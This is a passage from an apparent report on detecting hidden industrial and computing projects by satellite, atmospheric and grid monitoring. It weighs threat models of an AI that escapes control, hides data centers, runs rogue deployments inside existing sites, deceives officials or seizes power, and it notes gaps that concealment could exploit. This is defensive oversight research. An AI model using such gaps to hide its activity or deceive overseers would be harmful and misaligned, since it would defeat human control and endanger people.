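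Some satellites measure these gases in another way. Canada's ACE-FTS instrument, for example, looks sideways through the edge of the atmosphere at the rising or setting sun. The long path through the air makes rare gases detectable, but each measurement averages over hundreds of kilometres, mostly above the height at which factory plumes travel. The measurements are therefore useful for following global trends but can't help find a factory. Unlike ground stations, satellites also can't concentrate and separate the gases before measuring them.

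### Heat from roofs and flames

Every surface emits heat radiation in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Analysts can therefore calculate a surface's temperature from its radiation if they know how well it emits. A shiny metal roof emits less than a tarred one at the same temperature, so it looks colder than it is.

Temperature is an indirect measure of energy use. A plant may release most of its heat through cooling towers or into a river, so its roof can stay cool while it draws a lot of power. Sunshine can also warm an empty warehouse more than machinery warms a busy one. Images taken at night avoid much of this problem, and a series taken over several months is more informative than a single image. These problems matter especially for identifying data centers.

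Flames are much easier to detect. A gas flare burns at around 1,500 °C and shines most strongly at wavelengths where the ground gives off almost nothing at night, so it stands out even though it fills a tiny fraction of the pixel. VIIRS instruments on three American weather satellites cover the whole Earth every night and routinely record flares. This kind of evidence helped confirm the repair in Neuquén, where satellite images since 2024 have shown the flare burning and no further methane plumes.

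### Construction in daylight and under cloud

Optical images are photographs, often with a few infrared bands added. They show cleared land, foundations, roads and new roofs, and anyone can interpret them with little training. The Sentinel-2 satellites photograph each place about every five days at 10-metre resolution, which is enough to notice a large building. Commercial satellites can show objects well under a metre across, but customers usually have to order those images of a specific place.

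Clouds are the main obstacle, since they cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment. If a place were cloudy two-thirds of the time and each day's weather were independent, a satellite that passed every five days would get a clear view every 15 days on average. But cloudy weather comes in long spells, and some tropical regions go months between clear images. A satellite with a two-week gap between clear views would almost certainly miss a four-hour methane leak, but it could still reveal a factory that takes a year to build if someone compares the images.

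Radar works through cloud and in darkness because the satellite sends out its own radio pulses and records the echoes. Walls and metal structures reflect these pulses strongly, so a new building usually appears as a bright patch that was not in images from a few weeks earlier.

Comparing the timing of radar echoes from two satellite passes can reveal ground movements of a few millimetres. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites use waves about 5.6 centimetres long. If the ground rises 1.4 centimetres straight towards the satellite, the pulse's round trip shortens by half a wavelength, and a crest arrives where there used to be a trough. Where bulldozers have churned up the soil, the two sets of echoes no longer match at all, which is itself a sign of disturbance. However, ploughing, growing crops and rain have a similar effect, so analysts often need an optical image to tell a building site from a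 field.

### A location without a purpose

None of these methods shows what a building is for. McLinden and colleagues could confirm their sulfur dioxide sources only by checking each one against satellite photographs, databases of power plants and other records. They could not match twenty weak signals to any facility, though they thought some might be real.

Combining observations can narrow down the kind of activity at a site. Around the Persian Gulf, the missing sites emitted a lot of sulfur dioxide and a modest amount of nitrogen dioxide, and night images showed gas flaring at most of them. Cities had the brightest lights and the most nitrogen dioxide but little sulfur dioxide. This pattern suggested that the missing sites were refineries and gas plants, and the photographs confirmed it.

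This works because a refinery's emissions follow from what it does, but many activities have no such link. A generator produces the same exhaust whatever the electricity is for, and one steel-framed hall looks much like another from above, whether it holds furniture, servers or chemical reactors. In Neuquén, officials found out what was wrong by comparing the alert with the operator's report and then visiting the site. If an AI system had people build an undeclared plant, there would probably be no truthful report to compare with the images, and someone would still have to go there to find out what was inside.

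## Finding large computing sites from outside

A large data center is one of the few industrial buildings that analysts can often identify from above, because its computers need so much cooling. A hidden one would be a concern because someone with enough of the specialised chips that AI requires in large numbers could train a powerful AI system, or run many copies of an existing one, without oversight. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control would also need chips to keep running and to train a successor.

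Most research on finding such sites comes from work on verifying treaties on AI development, and it focuses on sites hidden by states and companies. Applying the results to a site that an AI system had arranged for people to build is an inference.

The useful signs of a large computing site are construction, heat and a large demand for electricity, since computing gives off no telltale gas. The most detailed public attempt to use these signs is a database run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The database currently covers 96 AI data centers, whose computers can together draw 15.1 gigawatts. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to 19.6 gigawatts, while New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts.

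### From a news story to a number of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search usually starts with company announcements, news reports, social media posts or other databases. For example, Epoch's analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts also find sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio, they found an Amazon data center and a Microsoft one.

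Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof; a row of backup generators beside it; and an electrical substation nearby.

Analysts then date the construction. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when crews clear the land and when roofs go on. For a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to 25 November 2021 and lists the first building under April 2024. Local permits give some details that the images don't show. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup generators usually burn diesel, and the application often gives the number of generators and the capacity of each.

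The next step is to count the cooling units, which requires much sharper commercial images, with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Epoch has compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and size of a unit's fans are good predictors of how much heat it can remove. One of the Omaha buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate of their cooling capacity is 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building gives the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

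Nearly all the electricity that the computers use turns into heat, so cooling capacity is a guide to power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch then multiplies IT power by 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for most other companies.

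The last step converts power into computing capacity:

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the other computing equipment.

Epoch expresses the result in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. For example, a site with 100 MW of IT power can run 80,000 chips if each chip accounts for 1.25 kilowatts (kW). If each chip is twice as fast as an H100, the site's capacity is 160,000 H100-equivalents.

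Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a site. Epoch sometimes learns the type from company statements, but usually infers it from what the owner was buying at the time. The type makes a big difference to computing capacity. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power in the database, 1,037 MW, and an estimated 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, 946 MW, but 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or about 50 percent more computing per megawatt. If investigators could not identify a site's owner, they would have no purchasing record to use, and their estimate of its computing capacity would be much rougher than their estimate of its power.

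### How far the estimates can be wrong

Epoch AI calculates that four out of five of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that means a range of about 71 to 140 MW. Where analysts had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's results were 77 to 118 percent of it. But Epoch had partly fitted the model to those same figures, so the errors could be larger at unfamiliar sites. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it.

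Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook the cooling units for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which need a different formula.

Several independent sources make an estimate more trustworthy. Epoch had six estimates of the total power of each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. The estimates were based on evidence such as the cooling equipment, the chips and direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

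### Nearly half of the world's AI computing

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide. It got this figure by comparing the capacity at the sites it had located with a total based on chip sales. Both numbers are uncertain, and the 90 percent confidence interval for the share runs from 30 to 79 percent.

The share has grown quickly. It was about 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* counted 75 sites in early August 2026, and the count is now 96. A small team using mostly public sources can therefore locate a great deal of computing capacity in a year.

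Much of the other 54 percent is probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch has not yet added, rather than in hidden ones, because Epoch gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then in the database were in China, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. The database is therefore much better evidence about the United States than about countries where companies and local governments publish less.

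The 46 percent also consists largely of sites that somebody had already announced, reported or applied for permission to build. It shows how well analysts can measure a data center once they have a lead, but gives little idea of how often they would find one that nobody had mentioned, which matters most for detecting a covert project.

### Images against announcements in Ajman and Memphis

Satellite images can also show whether a company's public statements are true. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites in detail. The first is in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each.

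| Date | Khazna's announcements | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None yet | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units |
| October 2024 | Work has begun, and the site will be operating by the third quarter of 2025 | The outline of the site and the first stages of a road |
| April 2025 | The steel structures are complete, and the first phase is due in December 2026 | Unfinished foundations |
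| August 2025 | – | Steelwork nearing completion |
| November 2025 | – | A roof well under way |

Khazna correctly said in October 2024 that work had begun, but the opening date it gave was unrealistic, since crews were still working on the roof in November 2025. Its April 2025 announcement about the steel was inaccurate, unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation's analyst allows. The April image was taken 18 days before the press release, which leaves a little room for doubt, but images from late May and June still showed crews covering the foundations with what looked like concrete slabs. Khazna postponed completion by more than a year, and the images suggest that the new date was much more realistic.

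The second site is Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which the AI company xAI built to hold 200,000 chips. Images show three substations. The city's utility had published capacities of 8 MW for one and 150 MW for another. The third was about as large as the second, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's statement that xAI would receive a further 150 MW, but the match is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been, because the utility announced the figure months before the analyst did the work. Epoch's method, which uses the cooling equipment, gave roughly 200 to 500 MW for the site, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

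Images also exposed undeclared gas turbines at Colossus. According to the Federation, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. Local people complained, and the company began to remove the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

As with the methane alert in Neuquén, there was an official record to compare with the images. People in Memphis knew where the site was, who ran it and how many turbines it was allowed to have, and someone commissioned a flight to check.

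### What the images leave out

According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing industry, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. They said it is hard to determine from the images how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they consume.

The Federation's analyst concedes that images cannot show the chips or anything else indoors, but argues that they are still valuable for checking visible construction independently and for making broad estimates of capacity. The two positions are closer than they first appear, since Heim and Pilz were discussing computing power and the analyst was mostly discussing buildings.

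Epoch's later results support part of each. Its checks suggest that analysts can estimate a large site's power capacity fairly well from its cooling equipment. But capacity is only an upper limit on the power the site uses, and a photograph does not show how fast the fans are turning. For the chips, Epoch still relies mainly on purchasing data, as Heim and Pilz's argument would suggest.

Heat images could help to show whether a site is running. SatVu (2025) published one of a bitcoin mine in Texas, at 3.5-metre resolution, and said that it revealed the site's activity, but SatVu sells such images. Even a perfect measurement of activity would not show who was using the computers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from others, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. If an AI system were using part of a known data center without permission,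 images of the building would not reveal it.

The Federation's analyst is also doubtful about searching from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic to identify without some prior idea of where they are, and recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. The analyst had worked on Epoch's database and is trained in interpreting images, and so had reason to favor the method.

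### The 10-megawatt figure

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and detect smaller ones less reliably. The sites in Epoch's database are well above this threshold, and the largest has about a hundred times as much power.

The explanation is again cooling. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, about 43 percent of commercial buildings with more than 18,500 square metres of floor space have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A 10 MW computing site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual enough to attract attention.

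The evidence for the figure is thin. It comes from a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a classifier that distinguishes data centers from other buildings. The classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to show where detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and add that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research. Deliberate concealment would make sites of any size harder to detect, but they consider it very uncertain how much harder.

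Recognising the data centers in a sample is also easier than searching a country, because a search covers a huge number of ordinary buildings. If the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, a country with six million commercial buildings would have 6,000 false alarms. Many of the correct detections would be irrelevant too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide in 2023, most of which would not have been built for AI.

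Inspectors could settle many of these cases quickly. The server racks and cooling equipment in a large data center make its purpose obvious to anyone who goes inside, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with an enforcement plan. Inspectors would need longer to find out what the chips are doing.

A site at the threshold will also be capable of more computing in a few years, because chips are becoming more efficient. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that could run 10,000 H100-equivalents today could run about 25,600 with the chips available in two years.

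### Looking for the electricity

Grid operators can also find large computing sites, because almost every large user of electricity is connected to the grid. The power lines and substations that serve a large data center are visible from space. The draft treaty notes that countries may be more willing to share electricity data than other kinds of intelligence.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines how small a load monitoring of the American grid could detect. The test case is a group of 16 H100 chips, the largest that the draft treaty would leave unregistered. Each chip, with its share of the server, draws about 1 kW, and cooling adds roughly 60 percent, so the group needs about 26 kW. That is about what 20 American households use on average, and far less than the 10 MW needed for reliable detection by satellite.

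The main idea is an energy balance. Electricity that enters part of the grid has to come out somewhere, so

unexplained load = power entering − power recorded by the meters further down − expected losses.

If a line supplies 1,000 kW, of which customers' meters record 940 kW and the equipment normally loses 30 kW, the remaining 30 kW is unaccounted for. Scientists apply the same reasoning to a gas in the atmosphere, but the grid has meters at many of the points where electricity leaves it.

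Parshall tested the idea with measurements from the California Institute of Technology campus. At a substation meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary equipment switching on and off changed the load by as much as 30 to 53 kW on a typical day, which could easily hide a 26 kW load switching on or off. Subtracting the buildings' own meter readings left typical noise of 3.6 to 5.3 kW. A 26 kW change was then five to seven times as large as the noise, even during the day.

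That margin overstates the method's reliability. Noise is not evenly spread, and about once a day the unexplained load still jumped by 19 to 24 kW when averaged over a minute or two. The 26 kW step was only slightly larger, so an alarm set low enough to catch it would have little protection against false alarms.

The campus was also an easy place to test, because its meters took a reading every second and the method had to subtract the readings of only about a dozen of them. A utility's distribution line may serve more than a thousand customers. Their meters typically record every 15 minutes or every hour, and the meters' clocks are slightly out of sync. Nobody has yet tried the method on such a line for this purpose, but Parshall suggests doing so next.

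### How British Columbia found stolen power

Utilities have used energy balances to find other hidden loads. In British Columbia, Canada, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s, mostly to run lamps. The utility, BC Hydro, installed new devices alongside its existing ones and compared the readings from about 9,000 of them to find where the power was going. It eventually cut the annual theft by more than 80 percent.

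Parshall estimates from police seizures that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kW. The figures are consistent, since 850 gigawatt-hours a year across 4,000 sites averages about 24 kW per site. A group of 16 AI chips would need about as much power.

This is probably the best precedent for finding small computing sites, because a utility did it across a whole province and the loads were of a similar size. But the growers were stealing electricity by bypassing the meter, so the utility supplied more power than its customers' meters recorded. A customer who pays for the power creates no such discrepancy, and the utility would have to notice something unusual in how that customer uses it.

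A large computing site's electricity use stands out most clearly because it hardly varies. Most businesses use much more power during the day than at night, so their average load is about half their peak. AI chips usually run around the clock. In one set of 796 measured buildings with average loads above 50 kW, only six had an average load above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month. The buildings were not a representative sample, but a model of the national building stock produced an even smaller share.

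Utilities already look for suspicious customers in similar ways. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers with average loads above 3.8 kW, which led to a lawsuit from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A utility in Washington State found home cryptocurrency miners by watching for sustained increases in consumption. Malaysia's national utility used smart meters to detect 5,133 electricity thefts between 2021 and 2025.

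A steady load does not prove that a customer is running AI, because cryptocurrency mines have a similar load. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. More frequent measurements might distinguish the two. During training, chips alternate between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. In one run with 16 chips, it swung by about 2.4 kW roughly every ten seconds. A meter that records only 15-minute averages cannot show these swings. Many newer meters could measure them if utilities reprogrammed the meters and had a way to transmit the data.

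### How many sites inspectors would have to visit

Some cases would remain unclear whatever the meters recorded, so Parshall also estimates the number of physical inspections a country would need. The calculation rests on a simple rule of chance. If a share s of the candidate sites contains hidden chips and inspectors visit n of them at random,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If one site in 1,000 had hidden chips, for example, about 3,000 visits would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

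Parshall finds that a target of 95 percent within two years usually requires fewer than about 30,000 inspections a year. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety in the United States, already carries out about that many. This suggests the inspections would be expensive but feasible for a large government.

The estimate assumes that inspectors always recognise hidden chips when they visit the right place. If they recognised them only half the time, they would need roughly twice as many visits, and sometimes more. The estimate also covers only sites that draw their power from the grid, in a country where inspectors can trust the utility's data. A foreign inspector would need the government's cooperation to get meter readings, but not to use satellites.

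### Tracking the chips themselves

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart give three reasons for thinking that governments should concentrate on tracking AI chips from the factory instead of hoping to spot secret buildings.

Buildings are an unreliable target because developers can increasingly divide one training run among several data centers, which makes the size of a single building a weaker guide to the size of the project. Most data centers also have nothing to do with AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, other kinds of computing accounted for more than 80 percent of data centers' power consumption, and some sites ran classified government networks that no country would want foreigners to inspect. Inspectors who got inside would still end up looking for AI chips.

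The third reason is that very few companies can make advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten describe steps in the supply chain that depend on even fewer companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

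Tracking could begin with a register of each chip's owner and location. Inspectors would count the chips in a data center and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Future chips might also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres from the server. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to four years to introduce, and it would work only if nobody could tamper with the chip.

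If a tracking system were introduced now, millions of chips would already be in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. This differs from the 46 percent of computing capacity that Epoch has located, because knowing who bought a chip does not reveal which building it is in. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Most of those may well belong to ordinary businesses.

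Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both buildings and chips, relying more on the chips, and see whistleblowers as another promising source of information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that whistleblowers and records of each chip's movements could still help if a developer divided its computing among smaller sites.

All of these proposals assume human opponents. Scher and Thiergart warn that a superintelligent AI might invent new ways of making advanced chips, which would bypass any monitoring of today's factories. They think it is probably futile to try to design a verification system now that would withstand such an AI.

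## Which dangerous projects an AI could hide

Finding a computing site would not reveal what an AI system was using it for. The system might be planning another project elsewhere, and some projects would be much easier to notice than others. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined three of the most extreme possibilities in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in May 2025.

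### The RAND scenarios

The three researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat". Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so a scenario in which billions died would not have disproved the hypothesis.

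The first scenario was nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI might lead to one. A government could bring AI into its decisions about nuclear weapons, an AI could deceive the people making those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons itself. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. The world has about 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone in such a scattered population or to contaminate all the farmland. However, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that names both nuclear war and malicious use of AI as extinction threats this century, though the likelihood of each is low.

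The second scenario was a pandemic. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The report could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

The third scenario, which the report calls malicious geoengineering, was the mass production of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. The team judged this a "true extinction threat" that might disprove their hypothesis, but they found it unclear what part AI would play in it.

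According to the report, an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. The ability to control key physical systems, such as chemical plants, through the computers that run them.
3. The ability to keep running with no people to maintain it.
4. The ability to win people's help by persuasion or deceit, and to stay hidden for long enough to succeed.

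The team concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. Exposing a project early would take away part of the fourth, but environmental monitoring could do that in only one of the three scenarios. That scenario is heating the whole planet beyond survival, because making enough gas would take an entire industry. An AI that tricked officials into launching existing missiles would not have to build anything, and biological work needs little space or power.

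### A few hundred megatons

Vermeer's article puts the amount of gas required at "a few hundred megatons" (a megaton is a million tonnes), which is less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year. Emitting 300 megatons evenly over a century would release 3 million tonnes a year. That is about 230 times the unexpected CFC-11 emissions that scientists noticed after 2012, which were about 13,000 tonnes a year.

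If the gas weighed as much per molecule as CFC-11, about 24,000 tonnes of it would add 1 ppt to the whole atmosphere. The yearly rise, before any natural destruction, would be

3,000,000 tonnes ÷ 24,000 tonnes per ppt = 125 ppt.

The CFC-11 excess made a difference of only about 0.5 ppt a year, small enough to be confused with the effects of weather or calibration errors. Neither could explain a rise of 125 ppt a year. Vermeer's figure is rough, and the true CFC-11 excess may have been half the first estimate, but the two rates are so far apart that these uncertainties hardly matter.

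The comparison suggests that existing stations would notice a release on this scale, probably within a year, if their instruments measured the gas. A gas that nobody was looking for would be harder to recognise. But a greenhouse gas warms the climate by absorbing infrared radiation, so a dangerous amount should also affect the infrared spectra that satellites record. This is an inference from physics, and nobody has had a real case to test it on.

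The Sociable describes a version of the scenario in which an AI stockpiles the gas and releases it later. Until the release, air samples would reveal only the leaks, just as they revealed only part of the CFC-11 that manufacturers had put into foam. Even a one percent leak from 300 megatons would put 3 million tonnes into the air. Stored as a liquid about as dense as CFC-11, the rest would fill about 200 million cubic metres, or nearly 80 times the volume of the Great Pyramid. The plants and tanks would be hard to miss in satellite images, though analysts might not know what they were for.

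After detecting the gas, governments would still have to trace it to its source and stop the project. Scientists never traced all of the extra CFC-11 to a region, and German authorities took years to act on a single SF6 source whose operator they knew. A signal hundreds of times stronger should be easier to trace and harder to ignore, but these cases don't show how governments would respond to one.

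The comparison also applies only to extinction. A much smaller release could still do serious damage, and the margin for detecting it would be narrower.

### Grading other projects

The table grades several kinds of project by how likely environmental monitoring is to detect them. The grades are based on human cases and published judgements, so they are inferences when applied to a project run by an AI system.

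| Project | Traces outside the site | Prospects for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production of strong greenhouse gases | Gas in the air worldwide, large plants | Very good for the amounts in the RAND scenario |
| Stratospheric aerosol release | Particles high in the atmosphere | Good for large releases, poor for small ones until the US system is ready |
| Nuclear facilities | Construction, heat, radioactivity if something leaks | Good after a leak, uncertain without one |
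| Computing sites | Construction, cooling equipment, power use | Good for large sites, though their purpose may be unclear |
| Robot-run industry | Construction, power use, waste, deliveries | Probably good for large new sites, but untested |
| Biological work | Very few | Poor |

Satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, but an AI system might not need a new site. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. The report assessed the risk of "rogue deployment" by agents that the companies already use internally. If such an agent misused computers in its developer's own data center, the extra heat and power use might be indistinguishable from that of ordinary work.

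Air-monitoring stations can detect even a tiny leak from a nuclear facility, but investigators would have to rely on inspections, satellite images and records of materials to find one that leaks nothing. None of these methods would help with RAND's nuclear scenario, which involves weapons that already exist.

Robot-run industry relates to the third of RAND's requirements, surviving without people. To do that, an AI system would need power stations, spare parts, replacement chips and a way to make or repair all of these. This would probably leave the largest physical signature of any project in the table, because robots need steel and electricity for the work no matter who controls them. However, a robot-run factory would have few workers who might report it. And if an AI system took over existing factories instead of building new ones, satellite images might show little change.

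Biological work, at the other extreme, can take place in an ordinary laboratory, and its outside traces may be no different from those of legitimate research. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, but this involves monitoring people for disease and would usually detect an outbreak only after it had started.

Earlier protection has to come from other sources, including AI developers. Anthropic uses automatic filters (classifiers) to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company failed to run them on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The lapse is not evidence that anyone misused the models, but if someone had, air samplers and satellites could not have made up for the missing filters.

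### Watching for particles in the stratosphere

Outside the RAND study, geoengineering usually means changing the climate to counteract global warming. One proposal, stratospheric aerosol injection, is to release a substance such as sulfur dioxide about twice as high as passenger jets fly. Sulfur dioxide turns into fine droplets that reflect some sunlight back into space.

Injection on a planetary scale could start to lower the average global temperature within months, according to Lazard (2026) in *Planetary Power*, a collection of articles from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. But the cooling would be uneven, and climate models disagree about whether some regions would get more rain or less. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, by Tang and Kemp, considers the method as a possible catastrophic risk. One well-known danger is that the warming would return quickly if large releases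 continued for decades and then stopped, because the droplets last only a year or two.

American satellites can detect large amounts of these particles but not small amounts. NOAA's *The U.S. is building an early warning system to detect geoengineering* (2024) reproduces parts of a New York Times article about a balloon programme meant to detect the smaller amounts. Congress began funding the programme in 2020, and it costs less than $1 million a year.

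Every few weeks, researchers in Boulder release a balloon that rises about 27 kilometres. It carries an instrument the size of a lunchbox that draws in air and shines a laser through it. The instrument measures the number and size of particles in the air from the light they scatter, and sends the readings to the ground by radio during the three-and-a-half-hour flight. Teams also launch balloons, less often, from Alaska, Hawaii, New Zealand, Réunion and Antarctica.

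Before they can call a reading suspicious, scientists need to know what is normal for that place, height and season. A simple measure is

anomaly = (measured amount − usual amount) ÷ usual variation.

As an invented example, suppose a layer of air usually contains 10 particles per cubic centimetre, and readings typically vary by 2. A reading of 11 gives an anomaly of 0.5, which is unremarkable, while a reading of 20 gives 5 and deserves a closer look. After only a few flights, nobody knows the usual variation well enough to do this calculation with confidence. Reflective, whose research roadmap covers stratospheric aerosol injection, warns that even scientists who released the gas themselves might be unable to tell their own particles from the background.

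NOAA therefore wants regular launches from seven sites for three to five years. Troy Thornberry, who runs the programme, expects that to be enough to identify unusual increases.

If a balloon detected something suspicious, NOAA would send up an instrument that can measure sulfur dioxide at one part per trillion. Staff would drive it to Houston and bolt it to a NASA research plane that can fly above 18 kilometres. Thornberry estimated that they could fly it within three weeks of the detection, before the plume dispersed, and that the flights would cost $1 million to $1.5 million.

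The last step would be to find out where the particles came from. Laura Swiler and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories have developed an algorithm that infers a plume's size and origin. They both built and tested it with data from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines. The eruption was an easy test because it was a huge, sudden release from a known place. A series of smaller releases from moving aircraft would probably be much harder to trace.

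As of December 2024, the United States was years away from being ready to detect a geoengineering effort. NOAA has been using high-altitude aircraft with 17 instruments to study how particles move and change in the stratosphere. Another task Reflective lists is modelling the signatures of different kinds of release so that scientists can compare them with what they observe.

A release that cooled the whole planet would have to be large and repeated, so satellites would probably detect it even without the balloons. The balloons are more useful for detecting a smaller release that might be the start of something bigger.

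### When secrecy is unnecessary

An AI system might not try to hide a project if it could find a lawful purpose for it. Companies already release particles into the stratosphere openly, or plan to. Chalmin's *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, an update from the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor, reports that the start-up Stardust Solutions has raised $60 million for outdoor experiments. Another company, Make Sunsets, releases balloons and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Authorities who detected these companies' particles would learn little that the companies had not already announced. International rules are also weak. Lazard's collection notes that the UN Environment Assembly has adopted neither of the two resolutions that countries have proposed on reflecting sunlight.

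This objection is strongest for projects whose danger depends on what someone does inside a building. A licensed laboratory or data center looks the same from outside whether its work is harmless or not. The objection is much weaker for the gas scenario, because hundreds of megatons of a strong greenhouse gas would be dangerous no matter why it was made, and atmospheric scientists would measure the same increase whether or not the factories had permits.

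People might also learn about a project and do nothing, as already happens with 87 percent of the UN's methane alerts. An AI system that was good at persuasion could make this more likely by offering officials a harmless explanation or casting doubt on the data. Misleading people about the measurements themselves would be harder, at least for gases that several networks measure. NOAA and AGAGE keep separate records, and scientists in several countries analyse them, so if the AI misled one group, others could point out the mistake. But a single ministry may decide whether to shut down a factory.

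A more fundamental criticism of the RAND study is that an AI already in power would not need secrecy. Critics point out that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered. If an AI gained control over people by similar threats, or by persuasion, it could pursue a lethal project openly and take as long as it liked. RAND's four requirements would no longer be a good guide to the project's difficulty, because they assume that the AI has to hide.

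The criticism is right that monitoring is useless once nobody can act on the results. It also implies that the most important events might happen before then and leave few physical traces. An AI system might gain influence through hacking, money or propaganda, none of which an air sampler can detect. Environmental monitoring would help only if the system needed a large physical project before it gained control.

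The same critics ask why an advanced AI would restrict itself to three methods that human researchers had thought of. There is no good answer. A large project would leave traces even if no one had foreseen it, but the AI might find a method that doesn't require a large project.

### What AI systems can do now

Most evidence about present AI systems concerns digital work. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents had to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. The agents recreated some programs that would take people weeks, but this is weak evidence that an agent could set up and run a chemical industry.

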